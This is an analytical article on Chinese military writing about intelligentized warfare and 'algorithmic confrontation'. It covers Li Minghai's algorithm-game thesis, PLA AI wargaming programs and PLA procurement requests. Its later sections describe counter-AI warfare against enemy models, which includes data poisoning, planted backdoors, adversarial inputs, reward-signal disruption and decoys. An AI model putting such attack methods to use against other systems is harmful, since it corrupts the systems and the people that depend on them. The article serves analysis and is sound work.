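# Algorithmic confrontation in Chinese military thinking on intelligentized warfare

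## How Chinese military writers came to expect intelligentized warfare

Algorithmic confrontation (算法对抗) is a term in Chinese military writing for combat between opposing artificial intelligence (AI) systems, in which each side tries to out-calculate the other's algorithms and make them fail. Most of the people who use it are officers and scholars in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party. It is part of a wider body of theory about intelligentized warfare (智能化战争), which these writers expect to be the next form of war, with AI as central as information technology is now. Most of this theory dates from after 2015. Chinese leaders have since adopted parts of its vocabulary, and foreign analysts read it for clues to how the PLA might fight, although much of it describes forces that no country has yet built.

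### What the PLA means by a new form of war

Chinese theorists divide military history into "forms of warfare" (战争形态). *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025), which compares Chinese and Russian military debates, lists the usual four as cold weapons, firearms, mechanization and informatization. Under this scheme, which has Marxist roots, each form arises in turn from material conditions, above all technology, and an army that fails to adapt will lose. The Party and PLA leadership officially define the prevailing form, and planners base the military strategic guidelines, China's highest-level instructions for preparing for war, partly on that definition. In the current guidelines, the prevailing form is still informatized warfare.

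Informatized warfare (信息化战争) is war in which networks, sensors and precision weapons decide the outcome. Mechanized armies had competed in the range and mobility of their platforms and the power of their ammunition. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan 2021) explains that in informatized war the links between platforms matter more, and each side tries to gather information and deny it to the other. This led the PLA to see modern war as systems confrontation (体系对抗), a clash between whole networks of sensors, commanders and weapons. An attacker can defeat such a network without destroying all of it. For example, an air-defence force that has lost its radars and command posts may still have all its missiles but be unable to aim them. PLA planners therefore look for nodes like these and for ways to cut the flow of information between them, by missile, jamming, hacking or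 psychological pressure.

The idea of intelligentized warfare starts from a problem that informatization created. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), an early and influential study of PLA writing on AI, cites Major General Wang Kebin, a former head of informatization on the PLA's General Staff, who described three stages. Digitalization put information technology into weapons and equipment, and networking then connected them. The connected systems produced more data than staffs could process, and the third stage, intelligentization, hands much of that work to AI. The reasoning had hardly changed nine years later. In *把握作战体系智能化演进特征* ("Grasping the characteristics of the intelligentized evolution of operational systems"), a PLA Daily essay of 12 November 2026 carried by China Military Online, Sheng Fei and two co-authors wrote that manual processing had become a bottleneck, and that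 using AI in the decision cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting would remove it.

Wang's wording allows the reading that AI is only a better tool for informatized war, but most writers claim more. Pollpeter and Kerrigan write that computers assist people in informatized war, whereas in intelligentized war AI takes over functions that people used to perform. Chinese theorists also hold that each form of war has its own kind of supremacy. Puranen and Kukkola trace a move from information supremacy, which means knowing more than the enemy, to "supremacy of intelligence" (制智权). The latter means acting on that knowledge faster, with better algorithms and data, while disrupting the enemy's thinking. Li Minghai went further in PLA Daily in January 2019, when he proposed that an "algorithm game" (算法博弈) would replace systems confrontation. The older term remains in use, however. Hope,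 in *New Quality Combat Forces Underpin Military Modernization*, quotes a People's Daily article of November 2025 that still described the focus of combat power as shifting from weapons to "systems confrontation".

### From the Third Offset to Xi's 2026 speech

PLA writers took much of this from the United States. In the mid-2010s the US Defense Department pursued its Third Offset strategy, which sought a lasting edge over rivals through AI, robotics, advanced computing and big data. Kania found that PLA researchers followed the strategy closely and borrowed American concepts of human-machine teaming without always defining them. The PLA had been slow to absorb information technology a generation earlier and feared a second "generational gap". AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 made the danger and the opportunity vivid, and prompted high-level PLA seminars.

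Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi argued in 2017 that AI would change how units organize, equip themselves and fight, and would lead to a "profound military revolution". He directed the Science and Technology Commission of the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the PLA. "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" he warned. He called the opportunity 弯道超车, "overtaking on the bend", meaning that a period of change gives those who are behind a chance to get ahead. Liu's statements are good evidence that a senior officer believed in the change, but weaker evidence about the PLA as a whole, because his commission oversaw research and had an interest in the conclusion. Kania also expected the PLA's services to invoke intelligentization when they competed for money.

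Xi Jinping, who heads both the Party and the Central Military Commission, endorsed the idea on 18 October 2017, when he told the Party's 19th Congress that the PLA should "accelerate the development of military intelligentization". Official documents were more cautious. The 2015 defence white paper had mentioned "intelligent" weapons only as one trend among several. The next one, the State Council Information Office's *China's National Defense in the New Era* (2019), named a form of war. It said that war was evolving towards informatized warfare and that "intelligentized (智能化, zhinenghua) warfare is on the horizon", in the translation given in the Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the “New Era”*. Analysts at Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS) read the phrase as a hint that China's leaders now recognized a new kind of war. "Hint" is about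 right, because the phrase places intelligentized warfare in the future and the same sentence describes the move to informatized warfare as still under way.

By 2026 the wording had moved from predicting intelligentized warfare to setting tasks for it. On 13 March the government released the outline of its 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030). According to Tang's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, its references to unmanned and intelligent warfare and to an "intelligentized military system" are the first in any five-year plan since Xi took power. On 30 July Xi told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, to expand military uses of unmanned intelligent technology and "gradually establish an intelligent military system", as Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026) reported. Xinhua's Chinese report, *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十七次集体学习时强调* (2026), gives the phrase as 智能化军事体系, using the same word, 智能化,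 that theorists use for the coming form of war. The leadership has therefore committed the PLA to building with AI, but neither the plan's defence chapters nor Xinhua's account of the speech mentions algorithms fighting algorithms, which remains a theory of individual writers.

### How much weight each Chinese source can bear

After the leaders' speeches and state plans, the most authoritative texts come from the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's highest research institute for military science. The Academy supports the Central Military Commission directly and helps to formulate strategy and doctrine. Its *Science of Military Strategy* is the nearest thing to a public statement of the institution's thinking on war, and it shows which ideas have become respectable among the people who draft doctrine. It does not reveal classified plans, and it can become dated. The 2013 edition, for example,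 appeared three years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. The National Defense University publishes a book under the same title, so citations need care.

That university educates the PLA's officers, so its textbooks and its professors' writings show what future commanders learn. The 2020 edition of its own *Science of Military Strategy* presents intelligentization as a chance for China to leap from trailing to leading. Individual professors speculate more freely. Pang Hongliang predicted in 2018 that great powers might fight limited wars mainly with robots, in seas and deserts far from cities. His post at the university gives the prediction some weight but does not make it PLA policy.

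Academic journals lie between these books and the press. The Academy publishes *China Military Science*, where senior officers sometimes write. In a 2026 issue, the major general who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University argued that algorithms should draw up optimal plans and that AI should automate decisions in real time, according to the Ukrainian news report *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (Сизов, 2026). This was a recommendation, though an officer of his rank has more influence than most essayists.

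The authority of PLA Daily's Military Forum page, where much of the writing on algorithms appears, is harder to judge. PLA Daily is the PLA's official newspaper, and analysts at the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute wrote that one of its articles on future air war had "the imprimatur of orthodoxy", according to The Washington Times (2026). Pollpeter and Kerrigan more cautiously treat such articles as signs of what the military community is considering, which may differ from policy. The evidence favours their reading, since the newspaper has published both writers who insist that people will always decide wars and writers who expect machines to take over. Publication shows that a view is permissible, and a run of similar articles shows that a topic has become a priority. The forum page also carries series explaining new regulations, which deserve more weight than a signed essay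 on war in 2050.

Technical journals and patents are the least authoritative sources on doctrine but the most useful for checking it. An engineer's paper on drone coordination is evidence that somebody has worked on the problem, and an essay on "winning mechanisms" can't provide that. But Kania warned that outsiders can seldom tell from such papers how good a system is, and that secret projects do not appear in them.

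The PLA has its own doubts about its theorists. Its Regulations on Military Theory Work, which took effect on 1 March 2026, set new rules for commissioning, supervising and evaluating research. Tang (2026), in *PLA Reshapes Military Theory Development System for Future Warfare*, quotes PLA Daily articles on the problems the rules are meant to fix, including "self-directed agendas, shortsightedness, and exaggeration". The PLA has not released the full text, so it is too early to say whether theory written under the new system will be more sober.

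### What the writers agree on

Pollpeter and Kerrigan's survey for CNA, an American research organization, is the most systematic look at this literature. They searched Chinese media from the day of Xi's 2017 speech to 1 December 2020 for "intelligent warfare" and "military intelligentization", and coded the 52 articles they found by theme. The articles came from six outlets. PLA Daily supplied 69 per cent, and authors at the Academy of Military Science wrote more than a quarter.

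Few of the articles define intelligentized warfare. Thirty-one discuss data, algorithms or computing power, and 34 discuss teams of humans and machines. Most writers expected people to stay in command, especially at the strategic level, with looser control over machines in tactical fighting, but a minority thought that speed and complexity would eventually force people out of command altogether. Many expected AI to speed up every stage of the decision cycle. Some concluded that AI would favour whoever struck first, and some that cheap robots would make war more likely. The writers also saw weaknesses in AI, which depends on electricity and networks, can be misled by corrupted data, and performs badly in situations outside its training. They worried about indiscriminate killing, operators growing numb to it, and who would be responsible for a machine's mistakes.

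The survey gives less support to the idea of war as a contest between algorithms than a reader of PLA theory might expect. Pollpeter and Kerrigan attribute the idea to "some" writers and cite four articles for it, plus two that express similar views. The sample also leans towards enthusiasts, because an officer who thought the notion overblown had little reason to use the search terms. Pollpeter and Kerrigan caution that their findings may not match what the PLA is building, since newspaper essays cover technical problems only briefly.

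They concluded that the PLA had not reached an official understanding of intelligentized warfare, which it would need before it could write doctrine. In 2017, Kania had similarly seen no "coherent, consensus set of ideas or theories" about AI in war, a view based partly on conversations with PLA academics.

Puranen and Kukkola, writing eight years after her, find more common ground. They draw six core assumptions from Chinese books, journals and newspapers:

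- Unmanned and autonomous weapons will do more of the fighting.
- AI will transform the networks that join sensors, commanders and weapons.
- Military units will become smaller, looser and more adaptable.
- The contest will extend to the enemy's thinking.
- It will also go on below the threshold of open war.
- AI will change the nature of military power, to the advantage of whoever masters it first.

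This consensus is about direction and falls short of a theory of how to fight. The method also makes it look somewhat stronger than it is, since the two authors set out to distil shared assumptions from a varied debate. The differing timetables show how much remains open. Hu Zhongqiang and Sun Jianfeng, in a 2021 book that Puranen and Kukkola discuss, expect the first phase to peak by 2030 and drone swarms that act largely outside human control to appear around the 2050s. They expect AI command of whole formations later but give no date. Sheng Fei and his co-authors also describe three phases in their November 2026 essay, but they define them by how far AI has reshaped the force and give no dates. Official sources place the world in the earliest stage and do not say when the next will begin. As late as January 2026, the Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?*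 described an internal debate over how far the PLA should use AI.

Comparison with Russia suggests that these expectations do not come from the technology alone. Russian theorists also foresee autonomous weapons and faster command, and also measure their country against the United States. But they mostly give AI a supporting role in command and fit it into older ideas about deterrence and sovereignty, whereas many Chinese authors imagine commanders and machines thinking together as a "hybrid intelligence". Puranen and Kukkola conclude that the two countries do not share a paradigm of intelligent warfare, though closer military cooperation could lead them to develop one.

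### Algorithmic confrontation and American "algorithmic warfare"

The American phrase "algorithmic warfare" sounds like a translation of these Chinese terms but has a different meaning. In April 2017 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, set up an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, better known as Project Maven. Its first job was to run image-recognition software on drone video, because the military recorded far more footage than its analysts could watch. In that usage, algorithmic warfare mainly means using algorithms to process data, and the enemy is something the software looks for in the images.

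PLA writers also want AI for that work, as their complaints about data overload show. In 算法对抗 and 算法博弈, however, the enemy also has algorithms, and these are part of what each side has to beat. 对抗 is the word translated as "confrontation" in "systems confrontation". It also means "adversarial" in machine learning, and the China Military Online essay uses it in that sense when it warns of attacks that mislead a system's perception. 博弈 means a contest in which each player must allow for the other's moves, and it is the word for "game" in the Chinese name for game theory.

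## The claim that the side with better algorithms wins

Li Minghai proposed the algorithm game in PLA Daily on 15 January 2019, and again in that year's second issue of the magazine *Qianxian* (前线). He was then a senior colonel at the PLA's National Defense University and deputy director of its centre for war and crisis response. Wang and Dotson (2019), in *The “Algorithm Game” and Its Implications for Chinese War Control*, trace the name to algorithmic game theory, an academic field that uses computer science, game theory and behavioural economics to study decisions among competing parties. As an example, they mention An Bo, a professor at Nanyang Technological University, who discussed how the field could help a state guard infrastructure and patrol borders with limited resources. Li applied the name to a much looser idea about war.

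### Li Minghai's argument

Li begins by arguing that information leads in informatized war, but machines become the main fighters (机器主战) in intelligentized war. One of his examples, according to The Washington Times (2019), was an assault in Syria in late 2015, in which Russian forces used ten ground robots and a drone against an Islamic State target and killed 70 fighters. Even if the account is accurate, it gives little support to the rest of his argument, because the defenders had neither comparable machines nor algorithms.

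Li then claimed that the contest changes from systems confrontation to an algorithm game. His reasoning seems to be that once both sides field networks of machines, the outcome depends on the software directing them. He called having the better software "algorithm advantage" (算法优势). In the translation in the Jamestown Foundation's *A Smarter Battlefield?*, the side with this advantage can "quickly and accurately predict the situation on the battlefield" and devise the best way to fight. He expected "digital staff officers" to take over some decisions from humans, and quantum computers to produce plans and countermeasures as fast as the enemy's situation changed.

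Li concluded that algorithm advantage governs advantage in war, and may even achieve "winning before the war" (未战而先胜). The phrase echoes Sun Tzu, who wrote that a victorious army wins first and then seeks battle. Li credits computation with the early victory that Sun Tzu credited to preparation and position. Wang and Dotson connect the idea to war control, the PLA's hope of precisely regulating a war's intensity. A commander who could foresee the enemy's reactions could escalate in measured steps.

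Wang and Dotson found no sign that the PLA had adopted these ideas as doctrine. They took Li's position, and the official outlets that published him, as evidence that such ideas were taking shape among the people who work on doctrine. The Jamestown Foundation's article called the ideas "aspirational" and noted that Li offered no concrete steps towards the "cloud brain" meant to link combat units. Some of his claims are hard to take seriously, such as his suggestion that massed robots might release more power than a nuclear explosion.

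The weak point in this claim is the step from computing to predicting. Li wrote that the side with better algorithms could disperse the "battlefield fog" that forms when nobody can process the data in time. Part of the fog is such a backlog, and faster software would clear it. But more computing power doesn't supply data that no sensor has collected, and the enemy is trying to stay hidden and may not yet have decided what to do.

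### AlphaGo as a model for war

AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in 2016 gave PLA strategists an example of a machine that planned better than human experts. Kania reports that the PLA held high-level seminars on the match that year, and that the victory persuaded influential strategists that AI could take an integral part in wartime decisions. They thought AlphaGo had shown an ability to analyse and strategize comparable to what war requires. One commentary likened the Go board to the battlefield. Kania observes that the PLA's thinking on AI had been shaped "not by war but rather by a game", although the PLA usually learns from foreign wars.

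The comparison is fair for planning. A Go player has to weigh local fights against the whole board and look many moves ahead, and AlphaGo did this better than one of the best players alive. The comparison is much less fair for the conditions that let AlphaGo become good. The rules of Go are fixed, so a program can work out exactly what each move does, and both players see every stone. AlphaGo could also play against itself millions of times and learn from each game's clear win or loss.

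A commander sees only part of the enemy's force and can't be sure what his own weapons will do. His opponent may bring in a new weapon or ally partway through the war, or change what he is fighting for. China also has little recent combat experience, having last fought a war in 1979, against Vietnam. Kania warned that the PLA might struggle to collect and share useful data even on its own forces.

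The analogy could hold despite the hidden information in war. Programs have since beaten professionals at poker and the video game StarCraft II, both games in which players see only part of what is happening. But these games also have fixed rules and allow unlimited practice. No simulator of war is known to be accurate enough for skill gained in it to carry over to real war.

In 2018, two Chinese civilian scholars, Feng Shuai and Zhou Yiqi, had made a claim similar to Li's. They expected data and algorithms to become central to strategic rivalry between states, whereas Li wrote about battle. They also worried about the "black box" problem, in which an AI system may recommend a course of action for reasons that its users cannot trace. This hardly matters in Go. Commentators at first took one of AlphaGo's moves in its second game against Lee for a mistake, but the rest of the game showed that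 the move was good. Commanders using Li's digital staff officers would often have to decide whether an equally strange plan was brilliant or the product of a faulty model before they had any result to go by.

### Predicting an enemy who hides

Game theory, the field Li's term comes from, provides a way to test how much prediction is worth. In an illustrative game with invented numbers, a mobile missile launcher hides at site A or site B, and the enemy has one strike. A strike on the wrong site always fails, while a strike on the right site succeeds with probability 0.9 at A, which is open ground, and 0.6 at B, which has better cover.

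| | Launcher at A | Launcher at B |
|---|---|---|
| Strike on A | 0.9 | 0 |
| Strike on B | 0 | 0.6 |

Suppose first that the crew habitually uses A 70 per cent of the time. Software that has learned this habit will always choose A, and the strike will succeed with probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. This closely matches Li's description of algorithm advantage.

If the crew chooses at random, with a 40 per cent chance of A, a strike on A succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and a strike on B with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Alternating between the sites, in any proportion, also gives 0.36. The chance of success stays the same even if the striker knows the 40 per cent figure and has a record of every move the crew has made. The crew finds the right figure by making the two strikes equally likely to succeed. If p is the probability of using A, then 0.9p = 0.6(1 − p), which gives p = 0.4.

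Sensing where the launcher actually is does help the striker. If a drone reveals the site every time, the strike succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.72, twice the earlier figure, although a crew that knew about the drone would always use B and hold the striker to 0.6. If a sensor names the right site with probability r, and r is at least one half, a striker who follows it succeeds with probability 0.72r. A sensor that is right half the time leaves the striker at 0.36, and one that is right three times in four gives 0.54. Algorithms can raise r, for instance by picking out a launcher in a blurred radar image, but they are then helping to find the launcher rather than predicting where it will go.

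Real crews are more predictable than this one, because roads, fuel and fear draw them to favourite sites and people are bad at being random. Good predictive software would therefore often beat 0.36. But the hider can easily cancel that advantage by rolling a ten-sided die, which is a problem for Li's claim. If both sides in this game play as well as possible, the result depends entirely on the weapons and sensors.

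The example bears on a worry in Taiwan, whose forces rely on concealment to survive a first attack. Chang Chih-wei (張志威), writing in the Taiwanese navy's journal 海軍學術雙月刊, argues that the AI systems in PLA wargames can defeat this concealment by filling in missing parts of the battlefield picture (態勢推補). In war, such software could reveal a hidden site, as a sensor would, by connecting it to evidence such as a fuel truck or a burst of radio traffic. But if the software had only a record of past habits, a crew could defeat it by choosing its site at random.

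### Simulations, wargames and real battles

Hu Jianwen and Wang Keqiang raised a broader objection in a PLA Daily article on combat simulation (7 May 2020). Officers often use computer simulations to predict the results of combat, but the predictions are often badly wrong. Some errors come from bad data, scenarios or models, which modellers can correct. Others come from the randomness of war. A complex operation has a wide range of possible results, so one run of a simulation, or even the average of many runs, may be far from what happens. Hu and Wang concluded that simulation is unsuited to predicting how complex systems will behave. They wanted officers to use it to explore a problem and diagnose weaknesses, and then to make their own decisions with a better understanding.

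This is a strong argument against anyone who expects a computer to predict the winner outright. It is weaker against forecasts that give odds, which can be useful even when the less likely side wins a particular battle. But odds are much less than the accurate prediction Li describes, and less still than victory before the fighting starts.

Hu and Wang also thought that wargames had become less effective as computers took them over, because a program can only vary what its designers thought of in advance and people had too few chances to intervene. They proposed leaving movement and energy use to the computer, and command decisions and damage assessment to people. Their evidence for the decline is thin. They point out that the most famous successes of wargaming came before computers, and name the Japanese studies for Pearl Harbor and Midway and the rehearsals for blitzkrieg. Midway is an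 odd example of success, since Japan lost the battle. By most accounts, an umpire in the Japanese rehearsal ruled that American bombers had sunk two carriers, and a senior officer overruled him. This supports the view that wargames are good at exposing weaknesses, but they only help if commanders accept the results.

*AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a US think tank, raises a related objection. It argues that American and allied forces could upset algorithm-generated tactics by doing something unexpected, which would require adjustments that AI cannot make. AlphaGo's match against Lee gives this some support, because in the fourth game Lee played a move that the program had not predicted, and it replied badly and lost. But it won the other four games, so the claim that AI cannot adjust is too sweeping.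 The objection is more convincing when the surprise is unlike anything in the program's training, such as a weapon that its designers had never heard of.

The best reply to all these critics comes from the PLA's work on AI wargaming. A planner needs only a plan that holds up better than the enemy's across the many ways the fighting might go, not a prediction of how the war will end. A program can search for such plans by playing many games against an opponent that fights back. Major General Hu Xiaofeng led this work at the National Defense University, drawing inspiration from AlphaGo. He has a large audience in the PLA. His audio course on the science of war had been played more than 33 million times on the PLA's education platform by 2020, according to the translator's note to *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, an article he wrote with Rong Ming for PLA Daily.

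Kania's *Learning Without Fighting* (Jamestown Foundation, 2019) describes Prophet 1.0 (先知1.0), a program from the Chinese Academy of Sciences that beat human teams seven games to one in September 2017, without human help, and top teams three to one that December. In April 2018 another "AI commander", Xiao Yi (小奕), won six games to two against players from the Academy and Tsinghua University. Later contests also set programs against each other, the closest anyone has publicly come to a literal algorithm game. Planners meant to move the contests on from simple land battles to war at sea, in the air and in cyberspace.

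Together, the two programs won 16 of 20 games against people. Twenty games is a small sample, but AI has improved so much since 2018 that the main doubt is now whether the games resemble war, rather than how well the programs play. Each match produces data for training the next program, which partly makes up for China's lack of recent combat, but the data reproduce any mistake in the simulator. If the simulator overstates a missile's accuracy, every program trained in it will learn to rely on that missile. Kania expected the move from game to battlefield to be difficult and asked whether the PLA might overestimate how far the games' lessons would apply. A narrower version of Hu and Wang's complaint therefore still holds: AI can find better plans within a model, but showing that the model is right takes outside evidence.

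### What the PLA asks companies to build

If PLA planners believed Li, they would want software that predicts an enemy's moves and generates plans to counter them, and sensors to supply it with data. The best public evidence of what they want comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposal that the PLA published between 1 January 2023 and 31 December 2024. A request for proposal describes what a buyer needs and invites companies to bid.

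The PLA is looking for help with decisions. In several requests, it seeks software that would gather news, social media and business data and forecast unrest, political tension or natural disasters. One request is for "trend prediction for certain types of events". Another is for a tool to help operational commanders plan their response to major events at home and abroad. A third describes a system that would control autonomous machines and support deep reinforcement learning, the family of methods behind AlphaGo. One system would direct more than 80 aircraft at once over distances above 200 miles. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA's distrust of its own officers' judgement gives it a particular reason to want such tools.

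Most of this is fairly different from Li's algorithm game. The forecasting tools track world events, and a program that warns of riots may not be good at predicting where an enemy brigade will move tonight. The control systems are closer to his idea because they would help machines fight together, but coordinating one's own aircraft is a different task from out-predicting an opponent.

The requests for sensing are easier to connect to success in battle. Those on targeting are mostly about finding, identifying and tracking targets. The PLA wants software that combines satellite images, radar and video, detects camouflaged targets, and helps missiles distinguish a target from its background. Many requests concern the sea, including ways to follow ships by combining several kinds of sensor, recognize submarines by sound, and build three-dimensional images of small underwater objects. Others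 are for data needed to interpret faint sonar returns, such as maps of ocean noise and salinity. In the terms of the launcher game, the PLA is trying to raise r. This is a sensible use of AI whether or not Li is right, so the requests are poor evidence that the PLA has accepted his theory.

They also look more like experiments than attempts to equip a force. Most have fairly small budgets, and many allow only three to six months for delivery. Probasco and colleagues found no request for a major weapon system, and they interpret the short deadlines as a sign that the PLA wants to learn quickly what works. But many requests exclude companies less than three years old, which shuts out some of the firms most likely to have new ideas.

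The figure of 9,000 covers anything that might support AI or autonomous systems, including virtual-reality equipment, smart manufacturing and data storage. The researchers used keywords and a language model to select the documents and read a large subset themselves, but they did not count requests by task or technique. Their claim that the PLA emphasizes sensing at sea is therefore an informed impression. Outsiders can't easily check it because the documents are no longer online and the study does not cite them individually.

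A request also shows only that somebody in the PLA wanted something, not whether a company delivered it, whether it worked or whether a unit uses it. The documents exclude classified purchases, and a program built to out-plan the American command in a war over Taiwan would very probably be classified.

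## Deceiving and disabling the enemy's algorithms

In the launcher game, better sensing helped the striker more than better prediction did. An army can therefore try to beat an enemy's algorithms by corrupting their sensor data, which may cost much less than building superior algorithms. PLA writers have developed this idea into counter-AI warfare (反人工智能作战), which means operations that make an enemy's military AI fail by targeting its data, algorithms or computing power.

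PLA Daily set out the concept in May 2025, very probably in "Focusing on Counter-AI Operations in Intelligentized Warfare" by Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie, which Morris, Gao and Wei (2025) list under 20 May in *PLA Watch #5*. Morris, Gao and Wei report that PLA strategists expect the United States to rely heavily on AI and want asymmetric ways to disrupt it. In the South China Morning Post's *How China's military might use anti-AI tactics on the battlefields* (2025), Lyle Goldstein of Brown University described the war in Ukraine and "hellscape", an American plan for a fight over Taiwan, as "wake-up calls" for the PLA.

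The same idea appears in American writing. Two months before the PLA Daily article, the C4ISRNET opinion piece *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence* (2025) called for a doctrine that would include polluting Chinese language models and using radio-frequency weapons against the hardware that runs Chinese AI.

### Data, algorithms and computing power

Singer and Graham (2025) give the fullest English account of the Chinese concept in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*, an article for the news site Defense One. They describe separate operations against each of the three targets.

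Operations against data feed the enemy junk data, insert corrupted examples into its datasets, or change how a vehicle appears to radar, heat sensors and cameras. Coatings and emitters can imitate another vehicle's profile, even its engine vibration. A learned model is vulnerable to this because it identifies tanks by patterns that separate them from other objects in its training examples, and some of those patterns may be easy to copy. For example, a model that recognizes tanks mainly by their heat may classify anything warm in the right places as a tank.

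Operations against algorithms use inputs designed to confuse the model and exploit its weak points. PLA commentators also recommend probing how the enemy's algorithms make decisions, then manoeuvring in ways their training did not cover, because models often fail without warning in such situations. Singer and Graham add that the PLA hopes to break the algorithms' "reward" signals, the scores a reinforcement-learning program uses to learn which actions succeed. Most such programs stop learning before they enter service, so this attack would work only on a program still in training or one that keeps learning in the field.

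Attacks on computing power can be "hard-kill" or "soft-kill". Hard-kill attacks are physical or cyber strikes on data centres and the links to them. *Emerging Warfare Dynamics in the Algorithmic Age* (Compton, 2026) describes a wider change that these attacks fit, from targeting tanks and aircraft to targeting critical nodes across whole societies. Soft-kill attacks flood the battlefield with electromagnetic noise and false signals. The enemy's computers need time to check and dismiss each false contact, and drones and command vehicles have limited processing power.

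These categories overlap, since junk data can both mislead a model and clog the computer that runs it. "Soft-kill" also has no settled meaning. In a 2024 study cited by Singer and Graham, PLA researchers use it for data pollution, backdoors and adversarial attacks, none of which depends on overloading a computer.

PLA Daily recommended hitting all three targets at once as the most reliable way to "break intelligence". That would leave the enemy fewer ways to recover, but the attacks can interfere with each other. For example, if the enemy's radar shows only noise, he cannot see the decoys meant to deceive him, and he knows that something is wrong.

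### Adversarial inputs, poisoned data and decoys

Writers on counter-AI warfare often run together three kinds of deception that demand very different things of the attacker.

An adversarial input is an image or signal altered, often in ways a person would not notice, so that a particular model gives the wrong output. In a simplified example, a model scores an image by adding up equal contributions from 10,000 pixels. An attacker who knows which way each pixel pushes the score can change every pixel by a tiny amount and shift the score by 10,000 times that amount. If he guesses the directions, most of the changes cancel out, and the total shift is typically only about 100 times that amount. An attacker who lacks this knowledge can sometimes design the alteration using a similar model, but it may not work on the target. On a battlefield, the alteration must also work despite changes in distance,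 angle and light, and the enemy may replace the model at any time.

In data poisoning, an attacker alters some of a model's training examples so that the finished model makes the mistakes he wants. If he plants a backdoor, the model behaves normally until a chosen signal appears, so ordinary testing may miss the flaw. The attacker needs a way into the training data, which armed forces guard. But they also train models on recordings of foreign ships, radars and aircraft, and a foreign military could corrupt those recordings by changing how it operates this equipment in peacetime.

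A decoy presents a false object to a model that is working properly. An inflatable launcher with the right shape and heat may fool a neural network, an older radar program and a tired analyst. The side using it has to know what the enemy's sensors measure, but doesn't need to know anything about the enemy's model, including whether there is one.

Many of the Chinese products that Singer and Graham list belong to this last group. Huaqin Technology markets camouflage against radar, infrared and visual sensors, and JX Gauss sells full-size inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts. Armies used camouflage and dummy vehicles long before neural networks, so these catalogues are weak evidence of a new counter-AI industry. Software firms such as RealAI sell a new kind of product that automatically searches for inputs that fool a model. The firms market these tools as defensive, but Singer and Graham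 think the tools also build skills for attack. This is plausible for general methods, but a foreign targeting system is much harder to study than a customer's own model.

AI may also improve decoys. According to Chinascope's English summary, an article that People's Daily republished on 1 January 2026 described AI-generated false targets that mislead enemy radar, communications and guidance systems simultaneously. It also described electronic-warfare systems that learn to interpret an unknown radar signal in seconds, where older ones might take hours. However, a system that learns in the field learns from the enemy's signals, so the enemy could poison its training data by sending misleading ones.

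### The exercise at Zhurihe

The best-known example of the PLA practising this kind of deception comes from Zhurihe, a training base in Inner Mongolia. In PLA exercises, Red is the home side and Blue plays the enemy. According to Singer and Graham, Blue launched a heavy night strike to destroy Red's artillery, and plumes rose from the Red batteries as if the strike had worked. Blue then began to move before Red could return fire. Exercise control stopped the exercise and revealed that Blue had already lost more than half of its fire units.

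The Red commander later explained that he had spread decoy guns across the range, and "professional stand-ins" that reproduced the signatures of units and troops. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting identified these as real, and Blue revealed its own firing points by shooting at them. Firing at real guns would also have exposed Blue's positions, but because Blue fired at decoys, Red's real guns were still able to return fire.

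The exercise is good evidence that some PLA units train to deceive AI-assisted targeting, but it does not clearly show how much Blue's AI contributed to the error. The explanation comes from the winning commander, who had an incentive to credit his own plan, and Singer and Graham give neither a date nor the number of decoys. A Blue force with only human analysts might have fired at the same false targets. The ruse required no knowledge of Blue's software, so it is weak evidence of whether the PLA could carry out the more technical attacks described in its theory.

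In August 2023, a PLA Air Force drone regiment added "real and fake targets" to its drills and made pilots tell them apart. This suggests that deception has entered ordinary training as well as showpiece exercises, but the drill tested people rather than models. A 2024 study that Singer and Graham mention proposed a way for underwater drones themselves to detect and ignore acoustic decoys when attacking a ship.

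### Fear of false data

PLA writers also worry that an enemy will deceive the PLA's own algorithms. In PLA Daily on 1 April 2021, Xu Zhengzhong and Shi Wenli warned planners against false data that hides the truth, small samples that pass for a full picture, and bad data that contaminates good data. They expected deception to spread from people to machines and to occur in both peacetime and war. They wrote that autonomous weapons might act irrationally after taking in bad data released by the enemy, and that headquarters might fall into a "data trap".

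Both of their main historical examples are ordinary deceptions of people. Before the Normandy landings, they write, the Allies sent two reconnaissance aircraft to the Calais area for every one over Normandy, and kept the same ratio for targets bombed and bomb tonnage. An analyst or a program that counted only flights and bombs would have expected the landing at Calais.

The other example is the battle of Maling in the fourth century BC. Sun Bin, who advised the army of Qi, had it light cooking fires for 100,000 men on the first day of its march into Wei, then for 50,000 and then 30,000. The Wei general Pang Juan concluded that more than half the army had deserted, pursued it and died in an ambush. Xu and Shi blame him for relying on small data. But counting more fires would not have saved him, because Sun Bin controlled how many there were. They more usefully suggest that he should also have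 looked at the men, equipment, fodder, horses and footprints, some of which would have been much harder to fake.

To protect the PLA, Xu and Shi recommend common data standards and AI that automatically screens out bad data. The screening AI is itself a model that an enemy can try to fool, so the PLA could still be deceived. They also want the PLA to produce bad data of its own to hide its intentions and disrupt the enemy's decisions.

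By 2025 the worry extended to the officers who use the systems. That April, according to Singer and Graham, PLA Daily warned that commanders could become dependent on technology and amplify the biases in a model's training data. Morris and colleagues review articles from May 2025 that describe some officers as relying too heavily on automated systems and many as still preferring intuition and experience to data, so the PLA has to address both problems in training its officers.

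### Training officers to overrule the machine

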